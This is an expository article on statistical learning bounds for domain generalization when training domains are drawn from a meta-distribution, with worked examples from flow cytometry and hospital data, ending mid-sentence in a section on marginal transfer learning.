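# Domain generalization bounds when training domains are drawn from a distribution

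## Domains as random draws: the setting and its assumptions

Domain generalization is the problem of learning a predictor from several related data sets and applying it to a new, unlabeled one. The data sets might come from different hospitals, patients or cameras, and their statistical properties differ. One branch of the theory assumes that all the sources, including the new one, are drawn at random from a single population. This assumption makes it possible to bound the expected error on a new source, much as ordinary learning theory bounds the expected error on a new example.

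The problem arose in the analysis of blood samples by flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical properties of single cells and produces a table with a row for each cell. A pathologist looking for leukemia needs to separate the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from other cells that can confound the analysis. This is done by hand, by drawing lines and polygons on a series of scatter plots, a procedure known as gating. Blanchard, Lee and Scott wanted to automate gating in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011). Laboratories keep archives of patients whose cells an expert has already labelled, and these can serve as training data for classifying a new patient's cells, which have no labels. But the distribution of cells differs from patient to patient, partly for biological reasons and partly because of technical variation in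 the measurements. Among the 35 patients in their experiment, the share of lymphocytes ranged from 10 to 40%.

Across patients, lymphocytes tend to score low on an attribute called side-scatter and high on another called CD45. Blanchard and colleagues used such trends to justify assuming that one underlying distribution generates the patients' distributions. Scott (2019), in *Kernel Methods for Transfer Learning*, lists other problems with the same structure, including detecting abnormal heartbeats in a new patient's electrocardiogram and finding defective microchips.

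### Domains, risks and the meta-distribution

A domain, also called an environment, is a joint distribution $P$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. It consists of the marginal $P_X$, the distribution of inputs, and the posterior $P_{Y|X}$, the distribution of labels given an input. In the cytometry problem, the domain is a patient and each example is a cell. For a program that reads chest X-rays, the domain would more naturally be a hospital and each example a patient. The analyst chooses what counts as a domain. If each hospital is a domain, a new patient at a hospital in the training data is a new example from an existing domain.

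Take a predictor $f$ and a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, for instance the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The domain risk is the expected loss on one domain:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)].$$

With zero-one loss this is simply the error rate at one hospital. The meta-distribution $\mu$ is a probability distribution over domains, and the average risk is the domain risk averaged over it:

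$$R_\mu(f) = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\,[R_P(f)].$$

Suppose that, under $\mu$, $f$ errs on 2% of patients in 90% of hospitals and on 20% of patients in the other 10%. The average risk is 3.8%, although no hospital has that risk. The average also weights hospitals by their probability under $\mu$, so a large hospital counts no more than an equally probable small one.

The learner knows neither $\mu$ nor any $P$. It has $N$ training domains with $n$ labelled examples $(x_{ij}, y_{ij})$ from each, and it can compute the average loss on those:

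$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_{ij}),y_{ij}).$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), or pooling, chooses the predictor with the smallest $\hat R(f)$ from some class $\mathcal F$. When all domains have the same number of examples, this is equivalent to combining all the records and ignoring which domain each came from. When domain sizes differ, the formula above still weights domains equally, whereas combining the records gives larger domains more weight. Pooling is a serious competitor despite its simplicity. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, collect several benchmark studies in which more elaborate methods barely improve on it, if at all.

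### The two-stage sampling model

The bounds rest on the following account of where the data come from.

1. Draw $N$ domains $P_1,\dots,P_N$ independently from $\mu$.
2. From each $P_i$, draw $n$ labelled examples independently.
3. Draw a test domain from the same $\mu$, independently of the others, and draw inputs from it without showing their labels.

The learner sees only a sample from each training domain, so it has an imperfect picture of each hospital from $n$ patients and an imperfect picture of $\mu$ from $N$ hospitals. Recruiting more patients at the same hospitals improves only the first. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the second stage of the analogy by treating each domain as a point in a space of domains, the training domains as the training sample, and the target domain as an unseen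 test point.

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, let the number of examples vary at random between domains, provided it is independent of the domain. That condition is probably false for many hospitals, since a large referral centre tends to see harder cases. They also study a looser model in which whole data sets are independent draws but the examples inside a data set may depend on one another in any way, as repeat visits by the same patient would. An undated research note, *Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data*, reaches the two-stage model by assuming that the order of records within a source carries no information. The records can then be treated as independent given some hidden factors specific to that source.

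These assumptions do not limit how domains may differ. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) state explicitly in *Finding lost DG* that two domains from $\mu$ can have different marginals, different posteriors, or both. A bound that holds for every $\mu$ therefore covers hospitals that use different scanners as well as hospitals whose doctors disagree about the diagnosis. The risk it bounds may be large, however, because there may be no single predictor that does well on all domains.

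### What the assumptions mean for hospitals

The training domains have to be independent draws. Five hospitals in one chain that use the same make of scanner and the same imaging protocol count as five domains in the formulas, but they may carry little more information about $\mu$ than one or two would. Shared scanners and protocols matter because these are causes of variation between clinical centres, according to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) in *Domain Generalization*. Their survey also suggests that $N$ is usually small in medicine. One benchmark it lists has 455,954 samples but only 5 hospitals, and another covers 6 clinical centres.

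The test domain must come from the same $\mu$, which means the new hospital must be drawn with the same probabilities as the training hospitals. Hospitals that share data for research are rarely a random sample of all hospitals. If they are mostly large and urban, then $\mu$ describes large urban hospitals, and a rural clinic lies wholly or partly outside the guarantee. In the cytometry experiment, all 35 patients were normal, so holding some of them out for testing measures the error on other normal patients. The error could be quite different on patients with leukemia, who are the main reason to do gating.

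The learner also has to know which domain each example came from. Pooling with equal sample sizes does not use this information, but other steps do. A predictor that uses unlabelled data from the test domain must be trained on inputs grouped by domain. Estimating the average risk reliably also depends on knowing the domains, because whole domains must be held out. Scott's test on cytometry data, for example, leaves out one patient at a time. If a data release has removed the hospital codes, a random split puts records from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, and the resulting error rate measures performance on new patients at hospitals already in the training data. Li and colleagues note that such an estimate is biased towards optimism.

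### Three neighbouring problems

In ordinary supervised learning, training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution $P$. Domain generalization is similar in that, if $f$ reads only the input $x$, its average risk across domains equals its risk on the mixture of all domains, which Zhu and colleagues call the "average" domain. But the training examples are not independent draws from this mixture. For example, patients at the same hospital resemble one another, so ten hospitals with 10,000 patients each do not provide 100,000 independent draws. If hospitals differ sharply on some question and patients within a hospital hardly differ at all, the effective sample size is nearer to ten.

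Domain adaptation seeks the best possible predictor for one fixed target, say St Mary's Hospital. It can use the same data as domain generalization, namely labelled sources and unlabelled target inputs, so Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues distinguish the two by how they measure success. Reaching the best possible risk on one particular target requires an assumption that ties it to the sources. A common one is covariate shift, under which the posterior is the same in every domain and only the marginals vary. Domain generalization instead measures average risk over random targets. A learner can approach the best achievable average without any such assumption, although that average is generally worse than what a predictor made for each hospital would achieve. Most adaptation methods also have to retrain for every new target, which Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization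 via Invariant Feature Representation*, considered a serious drawback when a new patient is waiting for a diagnosis.

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, supplies labelled data from the new task. Baxter's *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000) analyses a version in which the learner uses the training tasks to choose a class of predictors $\mathcal H$, then chooses a single predictor from it once labels from the new task arrive. The learner aims to make $\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_P(h)]$ small. The minimum is inside the average, so the predictor can differ between tasks, whereas domain generalization must use one $f$ for all domains. For example, if half of a group of otherwise identical hospitals write 1 for "diseased" and the other half write 1 for "healthy", any single predictor that reads only $x$ has an average error of exactly 50%. A class containing a perfect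 rule and its reverse achieves zero on Baxter's criterion, and a handful of labelled patients is enough to pick the right one.

### Where the setting came from

The meta-distribution also comes from Baxter's paper. In one of his examples, on handwriting, telling "A" from all other characters is one task, telling "B" from the rest is another, and a distribution over such tasks determines which ones the learner sees. He called this distribution, together with the set of possible tasks, an environment. The word causes a good deal of confusion because Li and colleagues still use it for the distribution, while much of the literature on invariance uses it for a single domain.

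In 2011 Blanchard, Lee and Scott kept the distribution over tasks but assumed that the new task has no labels. They called the problem "learning marginal predictors" because their predictor used the test domain's marginal distribution. The name "domain generalization" comes from Muandet and colleagues, who two years later kept the random draws but looked for features that stay the same across domains. Most later work moved to computer vision and, as Zhu and colleagues observe, dropped the test marginal, so the predictor takes only $x$ as input.

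### Measuring how easily a class overfits

ERM selects a predictor for its low training loss, so that loss tends to understate the risk. The size of the gap depends on how rich the class $\mathcal F$ is. Two measures of richness recur throughout the theory, and both are easiest to understand for a single domain.

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match pure noise. Attach to each of $n$ inputs a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the class do its best to agree:

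$$\hat{\mathcal R}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

For example, a class might contain just two predictors, one that always answers $+1$ and one that always answers $-1$. With $n=2$, the two random signs agree half the time, and then one of the predictors matches them perfectly and scores 1. Otherwise both score 0, so the complexity is 0.5. It falls to 0.375 with $n=4$ and to about 0.08 with $n=100$, because a long run of random signs is usually nearly balanced and both predictors then score close to 0. A class that could produce every pattern of signs would have complexity 1 for every $n$.

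The standard bound for one domain, in the form that Li and colleagues give, uses the same quantity with the losses $\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$ in place of $f(x_i)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R_P(f)\le \hat R_P(f)+2\hat{\mathcal R}_n(\mathcal F)+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $\hat R_P(f)$ is the average loss on the $n$ examples. The last term accounts for an unlucky sample. Because the inequality holds for all predictors at once, it holds for whichever one ERM picks.

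The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Take the rule "call a cell a lymphocyte if its CD45 level is at least $t$", with $t$ free to vary. For one cell, we can get either label by choosing $t$. For two cells with different levels, no $t$ makes the lower one a lymphocyte and the higher one not, so the VC dimension is 1. Adding a second condition, that side-scatter be at most $s$, raises it to 2.

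Baxter quotes a classical bound for a class of VC dimension $d$: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk exceeds the training error by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{32}{n}\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d}+\ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

For the CD45 rule, with 10,000 independent cells from one patient and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 22 percentage points of error. With a million cells, it falls to about 2.5 points. Bounds of this type are more useful for judging how error shrinks with more data than for estimating the error itself.

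The VC bound is loose partly because it has to hold for the worst distribution. Theorists often prefer Rademacher complexity because it adapts to the sample at hand and also applies to real-valued losses, as *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) explains. According to the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), if the VC dimension $d$ is finite, the Rademacher complexity is at most $\frac{3}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2d\ln(en/d)}$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows.

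## Bounding the average error of one fixed predictor on a new domain

### One predictor, chosen in advance

Suppose a company has a finished program for reading chest X-rays and wants to know its average risk across hospitals. It runs the program on $n$ labelled patients from each of $N$ hospitals, none of which supplied training data. Since the program $f$ was fixed beforehand, overfitting plays no part, and the measured risk $\hat R(f)$ is an unbiased estimate of the average risk $R_\mu(f)$. To see how far off it is likely to be, split the loss $\ell_{ij}$ on patient $j$ of hospital $i$ into three parts:

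$$\ell_{ij}=R_\mu(f)+\big[R_{P_i}(f)-R_\mu(f)\big]+\big[\ell_{ij}-R_{P_i}(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is the amount by which hospital $i$ is harder or easier than average, and it is the same for all $n$ of its patients. The second is the patient's own deviation from the hospital's risk. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the domain risk $R_P(f)$ between domains, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of the loss within a domain, averaged over domains. The measured risk averages $N$ independent values of the first bracket and $Nn$ values of the second. The two are uncorrelated, because the second has mean zero within every hospital, so

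$$\operatorname{Var}\big[\hat R(f)\big]=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nn}.$$

With $N=10$ hospitals, $n=10{,}000$ patients per hospital, $\sigma_b=0.1$ and $\sigma_w=0.4$, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.0000016. This value of $\sigma_w$ is roughly right for a classifier that errs on 22% of patients on average. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two terms, about 0.032, and it would still be 0.032 with infinitely many patients per hospital. Cutting $n$ to 100 raises it only to 0.034. Spreading the original 100,000 patients over 100 hospitals lowers it to 0.010.

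Treating the 100,000 records as independent would give a standard error of 0.0013, which is 24 times too small. The records give about as much precision as 170 independent ones would. Survey statisticians have long known about this problem. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2026) traces the idea of an effective sample size to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. In practice, $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_w$ need not be known separately, because the standard deviation of the $N$ hospital error rates, divided by $\sqrt N$, estimates the standard error. With ten hospitals, that estimate is rough.

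### A bound for every predictor in a class

The calculation is not valid if the same data were used to choose $f$. ERM picks a predictor that happened to do well on these patients and these hospitals, so the sampling of patients and the sampling of hospitals both bias its training risk downward. As with a single domain, the remedy is a bound that holds for all predictors in the class at once.

Li and colleagues proved such a bound in the first version of their paper. Let $\hat{\mathcal R}_{Nn}(\mathcal F)$ be the Rademacher complexity of the losses on all $Nn$ training examples, and $\hat{\mathcal R}_{N}(\mathcal F)$ the same quantity on just $N$ examples, one from each domain. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

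$$R_\mu(f)\le \hat R(f)+2\hat{\mathcal R}_{Nn}(\mathcal F)+2\hat{\mathcal R}_{N}(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2Nn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The theorem also requires the loss to change no faster than the prediction does. This condition is used only to replace the complexity of the losses with the complexity of the predictors.

The proof starts by inserting the average of the true risks at the $N$ training hospitals:

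$$R_\mu(f)-\hat R(f)=\Big[R_\mu(f)-\frac1N\sum_i R_{P_i}(f)\Big]+\Big[\frac1N\sum_i R_{P_i}(f)-\hat R(f)\Big].$$

The first bracket is the error from seeing only $N$ hospitals, and the second is the error from seeing only $n$ patients in each. The same argument bounds both errors, and we apply it to the patients first.

1. Let $\Phi$ be the largest value of the second bracket over all $f$ in the class. Replacing one patient changes $\Phi$ by at most $1/(Nn)$. McDiarmid's inequality says that a function of many independent inputs rarely strays far from its mean if no single input can move it much. Here it gives $\Phi\le\mathbb E[\Phi]+\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2Nn)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. The inequality requires independence but not identical distributions, so it does not matter that the patients come from different hospitals.

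2. To bound $\mathbb E[\Phi]$, imagine a second sample of $n$ patients from each of the same hospitals. The true risk $R_{P_i}(f)$ is the expected average loss on the second sample, so $\mathbb E[\Phi]$ is at most the expected largest difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping a patient with the corresponding one in the second sample leaves the distribution unchanged, since both come from $P_i$. Each difference in loss can therefore carry a random sign. Splitting the signed sum into its two halves gives $\mathbb E[\Phi]\le 2\,\mathbb E[\hat{\mathcal R}_{Nn}(\mathcal F)]$, and this is where the first complexity term comes from.

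3. That expectation is unknown, but the complexity on the actual data is close to it. One patient changes the complexity by at most $1/(Nn)$, so McDiarmid's inequality applies again and costs $2\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2Nn)}$. Added to the root from step 1, this accounts for the factor 3.

4. Now let whole hospitals play the part of patients. Replacing one hospital changes the largest value of the first bracket by at most $1/N$, however many patients it has. McDiarmid's inequality therefore gives $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$, with no $n$ in it. Comparing with a second set of $N$ hospitals, as in step 2, bounds the mean by twice the expected value of
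$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i R_{P_i}(f)\Big].$$

5. The true risks $R_{P_i}(f)$ in this expression are unknown. But each is the expected loss on one random patient from hospital $i$, and moving that expectation outside the supremum can only make the expression larger. What remains is the expected complexity on one patient per hospital, which produces the term $2\hat{\mathcal R}_N(\mathcal F)$. A last use of McDiarmid's inequality, as in step 3, brings the final root up to a factor of 3.

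Each of the four uses of McDiarmid's inequality fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, so by a union bound all four hold with probability at least $1-2\delta$. A similar argument bounds the gap in error between ERM and the best predictor in the class, with a factor of 2 instead of 3 in front of the square roots.

### Numbers, and where the bound is loose

For linear predictors $w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le B$ and $\|x\|\le r$, the Rademacher complexity on $M$ examples is at most $Br/\sqrt M$. The table uses $Br=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, so the bound holds with 90% probability.

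| Term | $N=10$ | $N=100$ | $N=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\hat{\mathcal R}_{Nn}$ | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| $2\hat{\mathcal R}_{N}$ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2Nn)}$ | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$ | 1.29 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Sum | 1.94 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

With ten hospitals, the last term alone exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. It remains vacuous for every class of predictors until $N$ reaches 17. About 1,660 hospitals are needed to bring the last term below 0.1. More patients per hospital would shrink only the two terms that are already negligible.

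The bound also does not depend on how much the domains differ. If all hospitals were identical, the data would be $Nn$ independent draws from one distribution, and ordinary learning theory would give an error of order $1/\sqrt{Nn}$. The theorem would still give $1/\sqrt N$, because step 4 allows replacing a hospital with risk 0 by one with risk 1, and step 5 uses only one patient per hospital.

The split into two brackets isn't strictly necessary either, because we can treat each hospital's whole data set as one observation whose value is the average loss on it. These $N$ observations are independent draws with mean $R_\mu(f)$, so the ordinary one-domain argument applies to them and yields a single complexity term plus $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$. Losing the terms in $Nn$ lowers the bound only slightly, but the complexity term is now computed from hospital averages and can be well below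 $\hat{\mathcal R}_N(\mathcal F)$ when hospitals are alike.

Wang, Bai and colleagues go further in making the bound depend on the differences between domains. They keep the complexity of the domain risks from step 4, and their confidence term is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{(C-1)\ln(2/\delta)}{NK}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how far the distribution of features in any domain can depart from the average distribution, and $K$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the feature space. As the domains become alike, $C$ approaches 1 and the term vanishes. However, the bound requires extra assumptions, including covariate shift and positive curvature, and its within-domain terms shrink at the slower rate of $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{Nn}$. In experiments on three image benchmarks, higher curvature usually went with a smaller gap between training error and error on a new domain, except when the new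 domain was photographs.

The same paper quotes a 2024 revision of the theorem of Li and colleagues in which, as quoted, the only confidence term is $5\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)/(2Nn)}$. This cannot be right. For a class containing a single predictor, both complexity terms are zero, so with ten hospitals and a million patients in each, the formula would put the error below 0.003 with 95% probability. The standard error in the example above stays at 0.032 however many patients there are.

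### Testing on held-out domains instead

Keeping some hospitals out of training brings back the simple situation of a predictor fixed in advance. Suppose $k$ hospitals are held out. Their average losses are $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $R_\mu(f)$, and Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\mu(f)\le \hat R_{\text{held out}}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

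For $k=10$ the margin is 0.39 at 95% confidence and 0.34 at the 90% used in the table, compared with 1.94 for the Rademacher bound. For $k=1{,}000$ it is 0.03 at 90%. The bound has no complexity term, so it is the same for a linear rule and a network with a billion weights. The margin for $k=10$ is still wide compared with a standard error of 0.032, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a predictor that fails completely at some hospitals and is perfect at the rest.

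However, held-out hospitals cannot be used for training. Using them to choose the predictor also widens the margin. For example, picking the best of 21 candidates on the same ten hospitals raises the 95% margin from 0.39 to 0.55. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which trains on all but one domain and rotates, uses the data more fully. But each domain is then used to train the predictors tested on the others, so the $N$ results are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to their average.

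So neither method guarantees much with ten hospitals. But the Rademacher bound still suggests, qualitatively, that extra complexity should hurt generalization to new domains far more than to new examples from old ones, because $2\hat{\mathcal R}_N$ in the table is $\sqrt n = 100$ times as large as $2\hat{\mathcal R}_{Nn}$. The best predictor for new domains should therefore be simpler than the best one for old domains.

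### Model complexity in experiments

Li and colleagues tested this prediction on data sets from DomainBed, a benchmark suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for comparing domain generalization methods. They used DINO, a family of image models trained without labels, to turn each picture into a fixed list of features, and trained only a linear support vector machine on top. They could then easily control complexity through $C$. The training objective is $C$ times the average loss plus $\|w\|^2$, so a small $C$ means strong regularization and a simple model. They tried values of $C$ from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{10}$.

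For each data set, they compared two set-ups with the same training and test set sizes. One trained the model on all domains and tested it on new examples from them, while the other trained it on three domains and tested it on a fourth. Accuracy rose and then fell as $C$ increased, and in every comparison the best $C$ was smaller for the new domain. The best $C$ for the worst held-out domain was close to the best $C$ for the average.

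Finding that optimum required the test results, which a real user does not have. A second experiment therefore compared two ways of choosing $C$ from the training domains alone. One validates on whole domains held out of training, and the other on held-out examples from the domains used for training. The table gives accuracy on the test domain, averaged over all choices of that domain, and the average natural logarithm of the chosen $C$. The first row uses raw pixels, and the others use features from the larger DINO model.

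| Data set | Accuracy, held-out domains | Accuracy, held-out examples | $\ln C$, domains | $\ln C$, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotatedMNIST (digits at six angles) | 71.6% | 71.2% | 4.97 | 6.82 |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 74.3% | 70.6% | −1.73 | 1.56 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 80.4% | 80.5% | −1.04 | −0.87 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 73.6% | 73.1% | −0.17 | 1.04 |
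| SVIRO (interiors of ten car models) | 97.2% | 95.3% | 0.21 | 4.85 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras at four sites) | 45.4% | 38.8% | −0.17 | 5.37 |

Validation on held-out domains chose stronger regularization than validation on held-out examples in all 11 comparisons, including five more with a smaller DINO model. Accuracy was higher in eight and at most 0.2 points lower in the other three, with an average gain of 1.9 points. The gain was largest on Terra Incognita, where validation on held-out examples chose a $C$ about 250 times as large. At one of that dataset's four cameras, however, validation on held-out examples gave higher accuracy, 47.2% compared with 44.4%.

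Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached the opposite recommendation using deep networks. Li and colleagues call their result decisive and blame the disagreement on the earlier study's coarse search, which used 20 settings and three random seeds per method. "Decisive" seems too strong for linear models on fixed features, especially as five of the 11 differences are half a point or less. The direction of the differences is still convincing, and the explanation is simple. Overfitting to the training domains cannot be detected by testing on held-out examples from those same domains.

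A third experiment extended the claim to small neural networks. The researchers trained two-layer networks with ERM and seven more specialized methods, then measured each network's complexity from the size of its weights. Complexity predicted accuracy on new domains fairly well, whichever method had produced the network. Stopping plain ERM at different times gave a similar spread of complexity and accuracy, about six points on PACS. This evidence is weaker than that from the linear experiment because stopping early changes more than the size of a network's weights.

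None of these experiments tests the bound numerically. Most of the data sets have four domains, but the bound needs at least 17 to be informative, and the photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches were not sampled at random from a population of styles. The results support the idea that new domains call for simpler models, but a different theory might also predict this.

### Measuring what the algorithm learned from its domains

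Rademacher complexity depends on every predictor in the class, including those the training algorithm would never choose. Several papers since 2024 replace it with a measure of how much the trained predictor depends on the particular training domains and examples.

Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, study hospitals or phones that train a shared model without exchanging their data. Their "clients" are domains drawn from a meta-distribution, so the sampling model is the same. For the analysis they draw $N$ pairs of domains and flip a coin for each pair to decide which one takes part in training. Within each domain they draw pairs of examples and flip a coin for each of those too. Let $W$ be the trained predictor, $V$ the domain coins, $U$ the example coins and $\tilde Z$ all the data drawn. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap between average risk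 and training risk is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;V\mid\tilde Z,U)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W;U\mid\tilde Z,V)}{Nn}}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I(W;V\mid\tilde Z,U)$ measures how much someone who knows the data could learn from the predictor about which domains it was trained on. It replaces the domain-level Rademacher complexity, and the second information term replaces the example-level one. If all domains are identical, the first information term is zero.

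However, the first term does not necessarily shrink as $N$ grows. Each coin carries up to $\ln 2$ nats of information, so if all the training domains can be identified from the predictor, $I=N\ln 2$ and the term is 1.18 for every $N$. With ten domains, keeping the term below 0.1 requires $I$ to be less than 0.05 nats in total. The paper's $1/\sqrt N$ rate holds if the information stays bounded as domains are added.

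The formula above also applies to the gap averaged over repeated training runs. A high-probability version adds a confidence term to each root. With ten domains and $\delta=0.05$, the domain-level root is 0.96 even when the information is zero. When training error is close to zero, another version improves the rate to $1/N$, but it multiplies the training error by a constant greater than 1.

These bounds can be accurate in practice. Wang, Long and Mao trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They sorted the images by label and gave each client two blocks, so most clients saw only a couple of classes. They then estimated a version of the bound that uses the information in the losses instead of the whole predictor. The estimates were below 1 and close to the measured gap. But computing them requires repeated training and data from the domains left out of training. Someone who has such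 data can test the predictor on it directly, so the bounds are better suited to explaining a gap than to certifying a predictor for use.

Filatrella and colleagues replace mutual information with a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the distribution of trained predictors shifts when one domain or example is revealed. For bounded losses, their result implies Wang, Long and Mao's, and it allows further levels of sampling, such as regions, hospitals and patients. They check their result on a problem that can be solved exactly, where the predictor is the mean of Gaussian data and the loss is the distance to a new point. The true gap is nearly proportional to $\sigma_b^2/N+\sigma_w^2/(Nn)$, the variance from the beginning of this section. With the numbers used there, the gap is 0.0019 and their bound is 0.011.

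*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound based on the mutual information between the predictor and each training domain. The bound does not require the training domains to be independent. Perhaps for that reason, it contains a term that does not shrink as $N$ grows: the average distance between one domain's risk and the mean risk, divided by the tolerated error $\varepsilon$. If domain risks are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, that distance is about 0.08. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound on the probability of a larger error is then at least about 0.8 for any $N$.

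### PAC-Bayesian bounds

PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the error of a randomized predictor, drawn afresh from a distribution $\rho$ each time it is used. The complexity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, which measures how far training moved $\rho$ from a distribution $\pi$ chosen before seeing any data. Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, prove a bound for meta-learning, in which $\rho$ is a distribution over learning algorithms. An algorithm that ignores the new task's data is just a fixed predictor, and for such algorithms their bound reduces to

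$$R_\mu(\rho)\le\hat R(\rho)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(4\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(8Nn/\delta)+1}{2Nn}}.$$

The divergence replaces both Rademacher complexities and appears under the same square roots as the confidence terms. With $N=10$, $\delta=0.05$ and a divergence of 5, the first root is 0.73, which is weak but still below 1. It stays below 1 up to a divergence of about 14. With 1,000 domains and a divergence of 5, it is 0.08. A large network could easily have a divergence in the thousands unless $\pi$ was already close to a good solution.

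*Guidance Not Obstruction* (2024) restates a PAC-Bayesian bound with a single root in $N$ and a Wasserstein distance in place of the divergence. A single root is enough because, as noted earlier, each domain's data set can count as one observation. The paper then uses the bound to argue for generating additional artificial domains. But $N$ is the number of independent draws from $\mu$, and synthesizing domains from the existing ones does not add any.

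Some PAC-Bayesian bounds do not assume a meta-distribution, and they can look much stronger. The bound in *Domain Generalization Guided by Large-Scale Pre-Trained Priors* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides the divergence by the total number of training examples, so that term is close to zero with 100,000 records. But the bound also includes a distance between the source domains and the target. More source data does not reduce that distance, and measuring it would require data from the target.

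## What unlabelled data from the new domain can reveal

A pathologist can separate the lymphocytes from the other cells in an unlabelled blood sample by looking at the clusters in a scatter plot. A predictor $f(x)$ that takes one cell at a time as input must use the same boundary for every patient. In marginal transfer learning, the predictor $f(P_X,x)$ can also use the distribution $P_X$ of all the patient's cells when it classifies each one.

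### The marginal as part of the input

The average risk of such a predictor is

$$R_\mu(f)=\mathbb E_{P\sim\mu}\,\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(P_X,X),Y)].$$

Blanchard and colleagues observed that this is the risk in an ordinary supervised learning problem whose input is the pair $(P_X,X)$. We can generate a labelled pair by drawing a marginal, then an input from it, then a posterior from among those that $\mu$ associates with that marginal, and finally a label. For yes-or-no labels, the probability of a 1 given the pair is

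$$\eta(P_X,x)=\mathbb E\big[P(Y=1\mid X=x)\,\big|\,P_X\big],$$

the average posterior over all domains with that marginal. With zero-one loss, the best predictor answers 1 whenever $\eta$ exceeds ½.

However, the training pairs are dependent, because all $n$ pairs from one hospital share the same first component. They are also not identically distributed once the hospitals are fixed, because each hospital's pairs follow their own distribution. Averaging over the draw of hospitals removes this difference only if all hospitals supply equally many patients, because the learner estimates each marginal from a sample, and an estimate from 100 patients is noisier than one from 10,000. Even with equal sizes, the training pairs contain estimated marginals, whereas the risk above uses exact ones.

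Ten hospitals provide only ten examples of a marginal, however many patients they have, so learning how the posterior varies with the marginal means learning from ten data points.

### A threshold that moves with the domain

Suppose domains differ only in a mean $m$, drawn from $N(0,1)$. Within a domain, $X$ comes from $N(m,1)$, and $Y=1$ exactly when $X$ exceeds $m$. A laboratory test whose calibration varies between hospitals would behave roughly like this.

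A predictor that uses only $x$ must infer $m$ from that one input. Given $X=x$, the mean $m$ follows $N(x/2,\,1/2)$, so $x$ exceeds $m$ with probability $\Phi(x/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This probability is above ½ when $x>0$, so the best single threshold is zero. Across all domains, $X/\sqrt2$ is standard normal, so $\Phi(X/\sqrt2)$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The overall error is the average of the smaller of $u$ and $1-u$ for uniform $u$, which is 25%. The error varies widely between domains because the predictor is wrong on inputs between 0 and $m$, which make up 34% of inputs when $m=1$ and 48% when $m=2$.

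A predictor that can see $m$ never errs. With $k$ other unlabelled inputs from the domain instead of $m$ itself, the best threshold is their sum divided by $k+1$, and the error is

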